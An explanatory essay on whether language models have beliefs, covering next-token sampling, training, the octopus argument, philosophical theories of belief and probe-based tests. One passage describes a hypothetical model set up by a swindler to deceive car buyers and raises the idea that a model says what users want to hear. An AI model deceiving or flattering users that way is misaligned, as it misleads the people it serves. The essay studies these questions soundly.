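# Whether language models hold factual beliefs

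## How a language model can say that pigs have wings

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a vast body of text to predict how text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people talk about them much as they talk about each other, saying that a model knows the capital of France or thinks that today is Tuesday. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether these words are literally true of a model. The disagreement matters most when a model gets something wrong, because a person who says something false while knowing better is different from one who never learned the fact.

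In a stock example, someone asks a language model for a few lines about farm animals, and the reply includes the sentence "A pig has wings." In a fresh conversation, the same person asks whether pigs have wings, and the model answers "no". The example is made up, but a real model once came close. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) reports that BERT, an early language model, ranked "wings" above "legs" and "fins" for all 19 kinds of animal in one test, none of them a bird or a flying insect. It is hard to properly ask which of the two answers about pigs the model really means without knowing how each came about.

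### From text to the next word

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary of tokens is fixed and usually runs to tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the procedure. The network takes in the text so far and computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, higher for tokens that fit better as the next one. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, which together make up the next-token distribution:

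pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. A separate routine, the decoder, then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 is chosen about three times in ten. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

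Suppose the text so far is "A pig has" and only two tokens are in the running, "legs" and "wings", with "legs" scoring 3.9 above "wings". (The scores are invented for illustration, and a real model would spread its probability over thousands of other tokens as well.) With two candidates the formula shrinks to

p(wings) = 1 / (1 + exp(3.9 / T))

At temperature 1, "wings" has roughly one chance in 50, or 2%, because exp(3.9) is about 49. Changing the temperature leaves the scores the same but changes this chance. It rises to 12.5% at temperature 2 and falls to 0.04%, or about four completions in 10,000, at temperature 0.5.

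According to *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025), almost all large language models sample in this way, with a temperature. Many systems also remove the unlikely tokens first. In top-p sampling, the decoder keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold, say 0.95. At temperature 1, "legs" alone passes that threshold with 98%, so "wings" can never be drawn. At temperature 2, "legs" has only 87.5%, so "wings" stays in the set and can be drawn.

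This loop partly explains the contradiction about pigs. Once the decoder has drawn "wings", the word becomes part of the text, and the network scores what might follow "A pig has wings", which could easily be a remark about feathers. "Do pigs have wings?" is a different text with its own scores, and no step in the loop compares the answer with a sentence from another conversation. Hydari and Iqbal also point out that, under controlled conditions, the same text always yields the same scores, and chance enters only when the decoder draws. A model can therefore contradict itself without any change in the network.

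### What the training aims at

The scores come from training, which has two main stages. Pretraining adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the token that came next in an enormous collection of text, whether or not the text is true. Pigs have four legs in encyclopedias, but they occasionally have wings in proverbs and children's books, so a model that predicts the text accurately should give a little probability to "wings".

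Developers then train the model further to act as an assistant, using example replies and feedback that rewards some replies over others. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this second stage should turn something like autocomplete into a system that does not state confident falsehoods, except where they are appropriate, as in fiction. They think it only partly succeeds, and they blame the way tests are scored. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

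*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the result in terms of a persona, the character a model speaks as. Developers use hidden instructions and further training to set up a friendly, knowledgeable assistant. The model continues the conversation as that character would, so it answers "no" when somebody asks whether pigs have wings.

### Assertion, belief and knowledge

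Here, an assertion is a statement that a model makes in its output, whether or not anything inside the model backs it. A belief is a state that represents something as true and guides what its holder says and does. Theories differ over exactly what a state must do to count as a belief, and it is disputed whether language models have any such states. People often assert things they do not believe, so assertion and belief can differ even in speakers who clearly have beliefs. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), a study of how language models handle such cases, treats the facts, the speaker's evidence, the speaker's belief and the act of asserting as four separate variables.

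A degree of belief is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly someone believes a claim. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* gives a simple example in which about half of all birds can fly and someone knows only that Tweety is a bird. Their degree of belief that Tweety can fly is then 0.5.

The 2% for "wings" seems a poor measure of how strongly the model believes that pigs have wings. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 multiplies that probability by about 300, and it would be odd to say that a decoder setting had changed what the model believes about pigs. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that temperature does not change what a model knows, only how the decoder explores an existing distribution. The probability also depends on the preceding words. After "The pig in the fairy tale has", "wings"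 would presumably score much higher, while any beliefs the model has about pigs would stay the same.

Still, a token's probability can behave much like a degree of belief when the format leaves only the answer uncertain. This is the case with multiple-choice questions, where the only plausible outputs are the letters A to D. Kalai and colleagues cite results showing that GPT-4's probabilities on such questions were well calibrated after pretraining. Answers to which the model gave 70%, for example, were right about 70% of the time. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, which is part of the training as an assistant.

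Philosophers usually define knowledge as belief that is true and well supported, so for them anyone who knows that pigs have no wings also believes it. They don't use "belief" to imply doubt, as everyday speakers sometimes do. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) contrasts "I believe it will rain tomorrow", which signals doubt, with "I know the Earth orbits the Sun", which does not.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) lays out a quick argument that models have beliefs: models seem to know a lot about the world, and knowledge is a kind of belief. The trouble is with the first premise. A person can learn which animals live nearby from tracks in the snow, but the snow knows nothing about animals. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) similarly distinguishes knowledge in a model, which is there for its users, from beliefs of a model. When a model correctly answers that pigs don't have wings,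 this shows that the information is somewhere in the system, just as it is in a printed encyclopedia.

### Five ways to the same false sentence

Perhaps the model lacks the fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a strong model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only have picked them up from its training text, and rare ones are easily missed. The paper proves a lower bound on the resulting errors: if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Training text also contains plain mistakes, which models copy. Neither explanation suits pigs very well, since large models seldom err on facts that come up often. (Few authors bother to write that pigs have no wings, admittedly,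 so a model has to gather it from what they do write about pigs.)

Random sampling can produce the sentence even when the model isn't missing any information. In the worked example, "legs" is much more probable than "wings", but "wings" is sampled anyway. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so if the model still writes that pigs have wings under greedy decoding, random sampling is not the cause.

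Wording can also trigger a strong association that overrides the relevant fact. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say "two", though they know that the ark was Noah's. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use this example in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* to explain a type of model error that they call a semantic illusion. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a user who wants to go to a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because the training text associates short distances with walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned. On 500 everyday questions with similar traps, error rates ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model. In a second test, models had to pick which of two similar scientists fitted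 a description. Many of the wrong picks came from models that answered correctly when asked about the deciding facts separately. A prompt such as "A sparrow has wings, a bat has wings, a pig has" might similarly lead a model to say that pigs have wings.

In other cases the context calls for something untrue. A user who asks for a bedtime story about a flying pig should get one, and a model told to play a farmer who is confused about animals should say confused things about them. Saying that pigs have wings is not a mistake in these cases, and it looks like one only to someone who hasn't seen the request.

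In the remaining case, something in the model represents the sentence as false, but the model still offers it as true to a user who wants the truth. In a person, this would count as lying. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model that a swindler has set up to sell cars. It misleads one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each buyer doesn't know. They think the model itself has no intention to deceive but is playing a character who does. The philosopher Ben Levinstein is less sure. In Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, he asks, "Does it make sense to say that ChatGPT thought it was true?" The alternative he raises is that it said what it thought the user wanted.

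This possibility is easy to confuse with a strong association, because in both cases the model has the right information but gives the wrong answer. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) call all such errors "dishonest" in *HACK*. That stretches the word, since the person who says "two" about Moses is not lying.

### Why one sentence cannot settle it

All five routes produce the same words. Telling the routes apart requires more output, both from the same prompt and from different ones.

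Shanahan and colleagues suggest regenerating the answer several times. If the model is making things up, its answers will vary widely, as DeepSeek-V3's did with the birthday. If it has stored a wrong fact, it will keep giving the same wrong answer. A deceptive character may be just as consistent with one user, but it can be caught by asking again in a context where a different lie would be useful.

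Kim and colleagues instead ask each question in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and decoder settings, none of which adds a hint. If any version produces the right answer, they conclude that the model can reach the fact. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they call the error a confabulation, a clinical term for sincere but false accounts, typically after brain damage. About ten paraphrases are enough for fairly stable labels. This standard is generous, though. On the median question that passed, a Gemma model answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly, and a Llama model 13%. The standard would be nearly useless for yes-or-no questions, since a model that answered "Do pigs have wings?" by tossing a coin would be right at least once in ten tries 99.9% of the time.

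Simhi and colleagues used a stricter standard, crediting a model with a fact only if it consistently answered direct questions correctly. They then looked for equivalent prompts that made it fail. To check the division between missing facts and unused ones, they also altered the network's activations, the numbers inside it while it processes a text, in a way meant to favor true answers. This cut errors by up to 22% where the model had met the standard for having the fact, and by less than 8% where it had not. The gap is modest, but it suggests that missing facts and unused facts are different conditions of the network.

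Asking the model what it believes does not help much. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* argues that a model asked this probably does not look up an internal record of its own state, and only has to give a reasonable reply of the kind its training favored. If the model says "no" when asked whether it believes pigs have wings, that answer is also an assertion, produced by the same loop of scores and draws as the sentence about wings. A single "no" therefore needs as much checking as the false sentence did.

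## Whether a model of text statistics can believe anything

Asking a model the same question in 30 ways is only worth the trouble if something behind its answers might be a belief. A well-known skeptical argument concludes that nothing is. In its simplest form it runs:

1. Developers train a language model only to predict text.
2. Predicting text means aiming at likely words, whether or not they are true.
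3. A state that does not aim at truth is not a belief.
4. So nothing in a language model is a belief.

If this is right, a model that writes "A pig has wings" neither believes that pigs have wings nor knows that they don't. It has no opinion on the matter, so neither of its two answers about pigs can misreport one.

### What a prompt really asks

The best-known version comes from *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024, first released in 2022), by Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London. Shanahan considers someone who gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was". According to him, this person is really asking which words are likely to come next, given how words are distributed in the vast public body of English writing, and not asking about history. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, as "little star" is for "Twinkle, twinkle" and "the Shire" is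 for "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to". A human reader sees a real event, the words of a rhyme and an event in a novel, but the network does the same kind of computation each time.

Shanahan then imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob and a simple chatbot which country lies south of Rwanda. Both answer Burundi. Bob understands that Alice wants to know, and he could check his answer on a map or argue it out with someone. The chatbot can do none of this. Shanahan thinks that knowing "Burundi" is a likely next word is quite different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. For example, "little" is a likely next word after "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle, twinkle, little" isn't a fact that anyone could know.

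Someone can complete "twinkle twinkle little" by knowing only the words of the rhyme, since there is no fact behind it. That doesn't show that prediction never involves knowing facts. Knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda would help a predictor complete many texts besides the sentence that states it, such as driving directions from Rwanda's capital or a list of Burundi's neighbors.

Shanahan's own conclusion is also more limited than that of the four-line argument. He thinks it is a category mistake to attribute beliefs to the bare network, which only turns a text into probabilities. Attributing them to a whole chatbot at least makes sense, but a simple chatbot still falls short of having beliefs because it can't revise what it says in response to evidence from the world. A system that looks things up comes a little closer, and one that answers questions about pictures may too, though it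 might say "dog" only because there is a kennel in the photo.

Some readers took Shanahan's 2022 paper to mean that a next-word predictor could never have beliefs. Shanahan (2024) rejects that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* and treats the question as one of when the word "belief" is appropriate. The word was originally used in situations like someone walking over to a pot, looking inside and reporting whether it is full. It fits better as a system gains vision, web access, the ability to run code and perhaps a body. Many chatbots now have all of these except the body, so by Shanahan's standard the word is less misleading than it was in 2022.

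People still object to attributing beliefs to language models. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) recounts how a listener interrupted a speaker for mentioning such beliefs. The speaker replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent.

### The octopus on the cable

Another argument for the skeptical conclusion is about meaning. If the word "pig" in a model's output isn't about pigs, no sentence containing it can express a belief about them. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention a speaker can use it to convey, such as getting someone to open a window. Understanding an expression means working out the right i from e. Text contains expressions but not the intentions behind them, so they conclude that a system trained on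 text alone can't learn the relation between the two.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. It imagines two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict the replies from patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and takes the place of one of the speakers. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker describes a new coconut catapult, it answers "Cool idea, great job!" because that reply followed similar messages in the past. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

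Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" They argued that more text would not solve the problem, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would need to memorize endlessly many replies. A current chatbot gives sensible advice when sent the same message, so their argument was a poor forecast of what chatbots would be able to do.

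The principle may be true even though the forecast was wrong, because Bender and Koller apply it only to systems trained solely to predict strings. They accept that photographs paired with text could supply some meaning. Computer code might too, because it includes tests that state what a program should output for a given input, but the learner would have to recognize them as tests. Most current chatbots have trained on images and human feedback as well as text. But if that is why they can help with the bear, the octopus is no longer a good model of them, because it learns only from text.

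A defender could instead say that giving good advice doesn't require meaning. Bender and Koller consider a similar move for machine translation, where high accuracy from text alone might only show that translating doesn't require understanding. What the octopus then lacks is the ability to pick out a coconut from a row of objects. This is a real limitation, but it seems too strict as a test for belief. Most people who believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda have only read it or heard it. (They did learn "south" and "country" partly by moving around in the world, which a text-only model has not done.)

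### Truth as a means to prediction

The step from "trained to predict words" to "nothing inside aims at truth" is the weakest part of the four-line argument. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. An investor who cares only about profit still has beliefs about companies, because those beliefs help her make money. In decision theory, an agent chooses by combining a probability for each possible outcome with a utility, a number for how much it wants that outcome. The agent cares only about utility, but it can't choose well without the probabilities.

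Natural selection similarly favors whatever helps animals reproduce, and accurate beliefs often help. Levinstein and Herrmann quote the philosopher W. V. Quine's remark that creatures that always draw the wrong conclusions from experience tend to die before they reproduce.

Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Language Models* that models learn to represent sentences as nested phrases without being trained to do so, because this helps them predict words. A simple training goal can therefore produce structure that isn't part of that goal.

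This means the argument fails as a proof, but it doesn't establish that models have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann mention theoretical work in which evolution favors misperceiving the payoffs of an interaction, and other work in which fixed behavior does better than learning from the environment. They conclude that the question is largely empirical.

Falsehoods in the training text are an obvious problem for their reply. In pretraining, the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose 80% of the texts on some subject repeat a popular error and 20% state the truth. A model that gives the truth a probability of 99% has an average penalty of about 3.69 at the word where the texts differ. A model that gives the error a probability of 80% and the truth 20% averages only 0.50, the lowest it can reach if it can't tell the texts apart. In this case,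 training pushes the model away from stating the truth.

That describes the model's output, but its internal representations could be different. If textbooks always state the truth and forum posts always repeat the error, a model can bring its prediction penalty close to zero by recognizing both kinds of text and keeping the two claims separate. But it could represent the claims as "what textbooks say" and "what forums say" without treating either as true.

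Knowing the truth is more useful to a language model when it helps predict many different texts, including new ones. Few documents contain the product of 348 and 27, so a model will predict the answer better by calculating 9,396 than by remembering what people have written. Facts also help a model predict fiction. A story about a flying pig changes one fact about pigs but keeps most of the others, such as that they eat and get wet in the rain, so a model that has the facts about real pigs will predict the story better.

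When nearly everyone repeats an error, knowing the truth barely helps a model predict text, so the model would probably copy the error. But so would a person who had read only those texts, and we would say that this person had a false belief.

The comparison with animals is still imperfect, because a rabbit that misjudges a fox gets hurt by the fox, whereas pretraining corrects a model only through what people wrote. Levinstein and Herrmann also leave open what kind of internal quantities a model uses. Someone who predicts coin tosses may estimate the coin's bias, although they see only heads and tails. A language model may well estimate similar hidden quantities, but it takes further work to find out whether any of them represent the world in a way that could be true or false.

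The premise that developers train models only to predict text leaves out the second stage of training, which uses ratings of the model's answers. Shanahan thinks this stage changes little. When asked about a controversial politician, the trained model produces words that are both likely and acceptable to raters, such as "a well-known politician". His view is reasonable for matters of taste and tone, but when raters reward correct answers, or a program rates them by checking a sum, the acceptable words are mostly the true ones.

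### Knowledge that does not guide behavior

A model may contain accurate information that doesn't guide its behavior as a belief would. In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) accepts that chatbots contain knowledge in the loose sense that a book does, but argues that this knowledge never guides how they act. An agent that acted on its knowledge would have behaved differently if its knowledge had been different. Broersen's main example is chess. Chatbots can recite the rules perfectly, including ones that many amateurs have never heard of, and they play fairly well, but then they suddenly make an illegal move. Broersen thinks that a chatbot's moves come from patterns in recorded games and its statements of the rules from patterns in chess books, with nothing to connect the two.

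To show that more training wouldn't help, Broersen imagines a model trained on texts that misstate the rules of chess but contain only correct games. The model would play by the correct rules but recite the wrong ones, and nothing in it would detect the conflict. On this view, ordinary models look consistent because the people who wrote their training texts were consistent.

The thought experiment shows that the training method permits such a split, but not that ordinary models have one. A child who learned good English at home and false grammar rules from a bad textbook would speak well but state the rules wrongly. It wouldn't follow that what people know about grammar never affects how they write. In a model trained on normal chess texts, the same internal state might produce both the rules it states and the moves it makes, and only an experiment on the network could rule this out.

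Broersen also assumes that a chatbot can act only by putting characters on a screen. Many models now work as agents, using tools, reading the results and continuing over many steps. In September 2026, Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 autonomous agents at OpenAI had found a singularity, or "blowup", in the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Such work would soon fail if the results that agents wrote down at one step had no effect on the next.

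A chess-playing agent can likewise write out the rules, test a planned move against them and choose another if it fails. If someone swapped in the rules of a chess variant, the agent's moves should change to match, so its behavior would depend on its knowledge in the way Broersen says is missing. Broersen admits in a footnote that hidden instructions already work like this, but adds that a model follows them only because it has learned patterns of obedience, and that the instructions create further chances for a mismatch.

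So the claim that a model's stated knowledge never guides its behavior is too strong for agents. But it still seems true that a model that can state a rule when asked may fail to apply it when nothing brings the rule up. Broersen answers the objection that people are inconsistent too by pointing out that people who notice a conflict between their words and their actions usually change one or the other. A chatbot often apologizes and then repeats the mistake. An agent that gets an error message can correct itself for the rest of the task, but the correction is in the text it is working on, so the next task starts without it unless someone saves that text or trains the model on it.

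### Statistics and reasoning

Being a statistical model doesn't rule out reasoning, though people often say it does. "Statistical" describes how developers made the system, by adjusting its numbers to fit a body of text, while "reasoning" describes something the system may do, such as deriving a conclusion from premises in valid steps. Both descriptions can be true of the same system, just as a pocket calculator both moves electric charge and adds.

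Shanahan found reasoning harder to rule out than belief, because logic doesn't depend on subject matter. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever these words mean. A system therefore doesn't need contact with the world to reason correctly. But Shanahan described models as mimicking well-formed arguments, and doubted that anyone could fully trust them. People can trust a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed logical rules, because each of its steps has to preserve truth.

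The AI proofs of 2026 make it hard to call this mere mimicry. In late October, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported in *Computational Complexity* that OpenAI had announced a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns the task of finding out whether a formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ assignments to try. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that the hypothesis was that the worst cases take exponential time. Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n), so the exponent grows more slowly than n.

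Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, checked the result, so there is no need to trust the model. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined the statement that Lean had verified and found it correct, with a weaker bound that is still below exponential. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the parts that make up a formula), far more than any computer could store. Discovering the result therefore took an argument, because nobody could have found it by timing the algorithm. The training text can't have contained the finished argument, because the question was open.

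A skeptic can still say that the models recombine methods described in their training text. An earlier case partly supports this. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the tools were not new and that people had to clean up the proof. But The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* quotes the mathematician Will Sawin as writing that no human had found it obvious why the key step works. Mathematicians also build most of their proofs from known methods, which is still called reasoning.

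None of this settles whether the models believe anything. Logic doesn't depend on subject matter, so it is possible to reason from premises without believing them. A mathematician proving something by contradiction starts by assuming a claim they expect to refute. The proof assistant Lean checks every step of a proof, but hardly anyone would say it believes the theorem.

According to Scientific American, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had probably made little progress on the conjecture about points because they believed it was true. This belief affected where they looked, although it was not a premise in any of their proofs. To say the same of a model, we would need evidence that it takes some claim to be true and relies on that claim in tasks where nobody has supplied it.

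A finished proof is not evidence that the model believes its conclusion, because writing the proof doesn't change the numbers in the network. In a fresh conversation, the model that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis might well say that most experts think the hypothesis is true, because that is what its training text suggests.

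## What a state must do to count as a belief

A model can write out a proof without believing its conclusion, and it can answer "no" when asked whether pigs have wings without believing that they don't. What else it would need in order to believe these things depends on what a belief is. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) describes believing something as regarding it as true. Few philosophers would object to that description, but they disagree about what regarding something as true consists of. Some look for an item stored in the mind, which for a language model means examining the network. Others look for a pattern in what someone does, which for a language model means examining its answers.

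### Beliefs as inner representations

Representationalism is the view that a belief is an inner representation that plays a certain role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates it with Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and then forgets about it. Days later, while watching a video about molluscs with their daughter, Kai remembers the fact and tells her. On this view, Kai stored a representation of the fact while reading, and it later caused the remark.

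To count as a belief, a representation must be available for drawing conclusions and deciding what to do. Storing it isn't enough, since someone may remember "pigs have wings" as a line from a poem without believing it.

Representationalists also have to say what makes an inner state represent anything. The philosopher Fred Dretske answered that a state represents a feature of the world if it has the function of tracking that feature. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this steers them downward, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them, so on his account the magnets represent the direction of safer water. Dretske did not think the bacteria had beliefs, because in his view belief requires many such systems working together to guide behavior, some of them learned. He regarded the exact number as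 a matter of terminology.

A representationalist would look in a language model for activations that represent the claim that pigs have wings and mark it as false. They would then check whether this mark affects what the model writes. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) that representationalism is probably the dominant view, although he prefers a rival one.

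### Beliefs as patterns of behavior

According to the rival view, dispositionalism, believing something means being disposed to act and react as though it were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an alien called Rudolfo who arrives by spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic activist. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes US tax returns are normally due on April 15, even if nobody knows what is inside his head.

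Beliefs are hard to match with particular behavior. People who believe that it is raining take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry, and a Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to hide it. Schwitzgebel therefore also counts private reactions, such as silent thoughts and feelings of surprise, and requires only that someone fit the typical pattern for a belief well enough.

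Schwitzgebel describes cases of what he calls in-between belief. In one, a man learns that the bridge on his way to work has closed for repairs. He would tell anyone who asked that it was closed, but he keeps driving toward it in the mornings. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described what the man does and doesn't do, there is no further fact about whether he really believes the bridge is closed. A model that denies that pigs have wings when asked, but gives them wings when describing a farm, might be a similar case.

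Schwitzgebel claims that representationalism can't handle such cases, but a representationalist could say that the man has stored the fact about the bridge and doesn't retrieve it while driving. That explains why a reminder would make him turn around, whereas a list of his dispositions only includes the fact that it would. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that Schwitzgebel's changes to dispositionalism fail to rescue it.

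According to "wide" dispositionalism, beliefs require feelings, so a model without consciousness can't have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes this view from "narrow" dispositionalism, which leaves feelings out, and concludes that agents built on language models have beliefs on every workable narrow version. It calls the wide version coherent but points out that most theories posit no necessary link between belief and consciousness.

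Interpretationism also starts from behavior, but it considers beliefs and desires together. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Heddy boards up her windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on supplies. An observer can make sense of this by assuming that she believes a hurricane may be coming and wants to be safe, but could not hope to predict it from physics and biology. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that having a belief is just behaving in a way that such assumptions predict well. He accepted that, on this view, a sophisticated chess computer could have beliefs, and that two interpretations might fit equally well, in which case neither would be the correct one.

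*AI Wellbeing* notes that some pure versions of interpretationism might imply that even thermometers have beliefs, and that other versions avoid this by adding background conditions. The approach looks promising for current chatbots, since *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models, unlike early ones, behave coherently enough that we can predict what they do by attributing beliefs to them.

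An interpretationist can also make sense of some false sentences. If a model outputs "Pigs have wings" while entertaining a child, the best interpretation may be that it wants to amuse the child and believes that pigs have no wings.

### Truth as the standard of correctness

In *Are language models rational?*, the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and three computer scientists argue that a state can represent the world accurately and still not be a belief. They compare a model with a dictionary, which carries information, as tracks in the snow do, but doesn't seem to know anything.

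Beliefs differ from other states in their standard of correctness, because a belief is defective whenever it is false. Someone who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant can imagine that they are without making a mistake, but believing it would be a mistake, even if the belief gave them confidence in the kitchen.

According to Hofweber and colleagues, the internal states of a model that has only been through pretraining are judged by how well they help predict text, rather than by whether they are true. An accurate picture of the world may well help with prediction, but a simpler, false one might sometimes help more, and pretraining would then give no reason to call it defective. So these states are not beliefs, even when they are true.

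The later stage of training, in which human raters reward truthful answers, can give a model's internal states the further function of being true. Hofweber and colleagues think that these states can then become beliefs. Connecting a model to a camera might have the same effect, as might training it on text chosen for being true, though text that merely happened to be true would not be enough. They admit that raters can reward only what the raters think is true, but add that similar doubts arise about human perception.

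This argument has the odd consequence that one of two networks with identical weights could have beliefs while the other had none, because developers had trained only the first to be truthful. The two would respond identically to everything, so the difference matters little for predicting what a model will do next. A standard of correctness also isn't enough to make a state a belief, since a false dictionary entry is a mistake too, and dictionaries have no beliefs.

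### When a model ought to be consistent

Hofweber and colleagues use the same reasoning to decide when a model should have consistent beliefs. They distinguish being irrational, like a person who holds contradictory beliefs, from being arational, like a toaster, to which the rules of rationality don't apply. People ought to be consistent because they are trying to represent the world, which contains no contradictions. A pretrained model is arational because it is trained to capture a body of text that is full of contradictions, and when it contradicts itself, it may be capturing that text accurately. Once developers have trained it to be truthful, contradictions become a fault, because two contradictory beliefs can't both be true.

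Rules of consistency also apply to degrees of belief, but these first need a definition that works for a model. Hofweber and colleagues ask the model "Is it the case that p?", where p is some claim, and compare the probabilities of its possible replies:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here cr(p) is the model's degree of belief in p, as(p) is the total probability of all the ways of agreeing, such as "yes" and "sure", and ds(p) is the total for all the ways of disagreeing. Suppose a model is asked whether pigs have wings, and it gives a probability of 1.8% to agreeing, 88.2% to disagreeing and 10% to evasive replies. Its degree of belief that pigs have wings is then 1.8 / (1.8 + 88.2), or 2%.

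This is a better measure than the probability of "wings" after "A pig has", which depends on what kind of text the sentence comes from. But it still assumes that the model answers sincerely. Hofweber and colleagues say it captures only "revealed belief" and would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

The formula doesn't force the degrees of belief in a claim and its opposite to add up to 1, so a model can break this law of probability. Suppose its degree of belief is 0.1 that pigs have wings and 0.7 that they don't. One way to score these numbers is to square each one's distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, and add the squares, so that a lower score is better. If pigs have no wings, the model scores 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10, but it would score 0.08 with degrees of belief of 0.2 and 0.8. If pigs do have wings, the original numbers score 1.30 and the new ones 1.28. The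 new numbers are closer to the truth either way, so a model that aims at truth has a reason to prefer them. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for every set of degrees of belief that breaks the laws of probability, there is another set that is closer to the truth whatever the facts are.

When a chatbot contradicts itself, it is hard in practice to tell whether it has failed to be rational or has learned its training text well, because its developers trained it on contradictory text and then trained it to be truthful. Hofweber and colleagues suggest separating these explanations by training a new model on text with a controlled amount of contradiction. In their related experiments, the model's probabilities seemed to track how incoherent the text was.

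### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) turns these ideas into conditions that researchers can test. Researchers can learn which of two claims a person thinks more likely by offering a dollar if the claim they pick is true. A model can't collect the dollar and may not want it, but researchers can inspect and change every number in its network, which they can't do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, usually with a probe, a small classifier that reads some property from the activations. Their conditions are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a representation can meet each to a varying degree.

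Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right about claims that the model should have true beliefs about. This matters because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Interpreters of an unknown human language similarly assume that its speakers are right about whether it is raining, but don't assume the same about monetary policy. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that had been over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had apparently found something that correlated with truth only in sentences without negation.

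A representation is coherent if it treats logically related sentences consistently. It should rate "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same, and it should remain consistent when claims are joined by "and". Otherwise, it would be unclear what the model took the world to be like. For example, a representation that marked both "pigs have wings" and "pigs do not have wings" as false would be incoherent. Researchers can check coherence even when nobody knows the answer. The number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd, so a coherent representation should not mark both possibilities as false. But coherence is a weak test by itself, since a representation of what most Westerners believe can be nearly as coherent as a representation of what is true.

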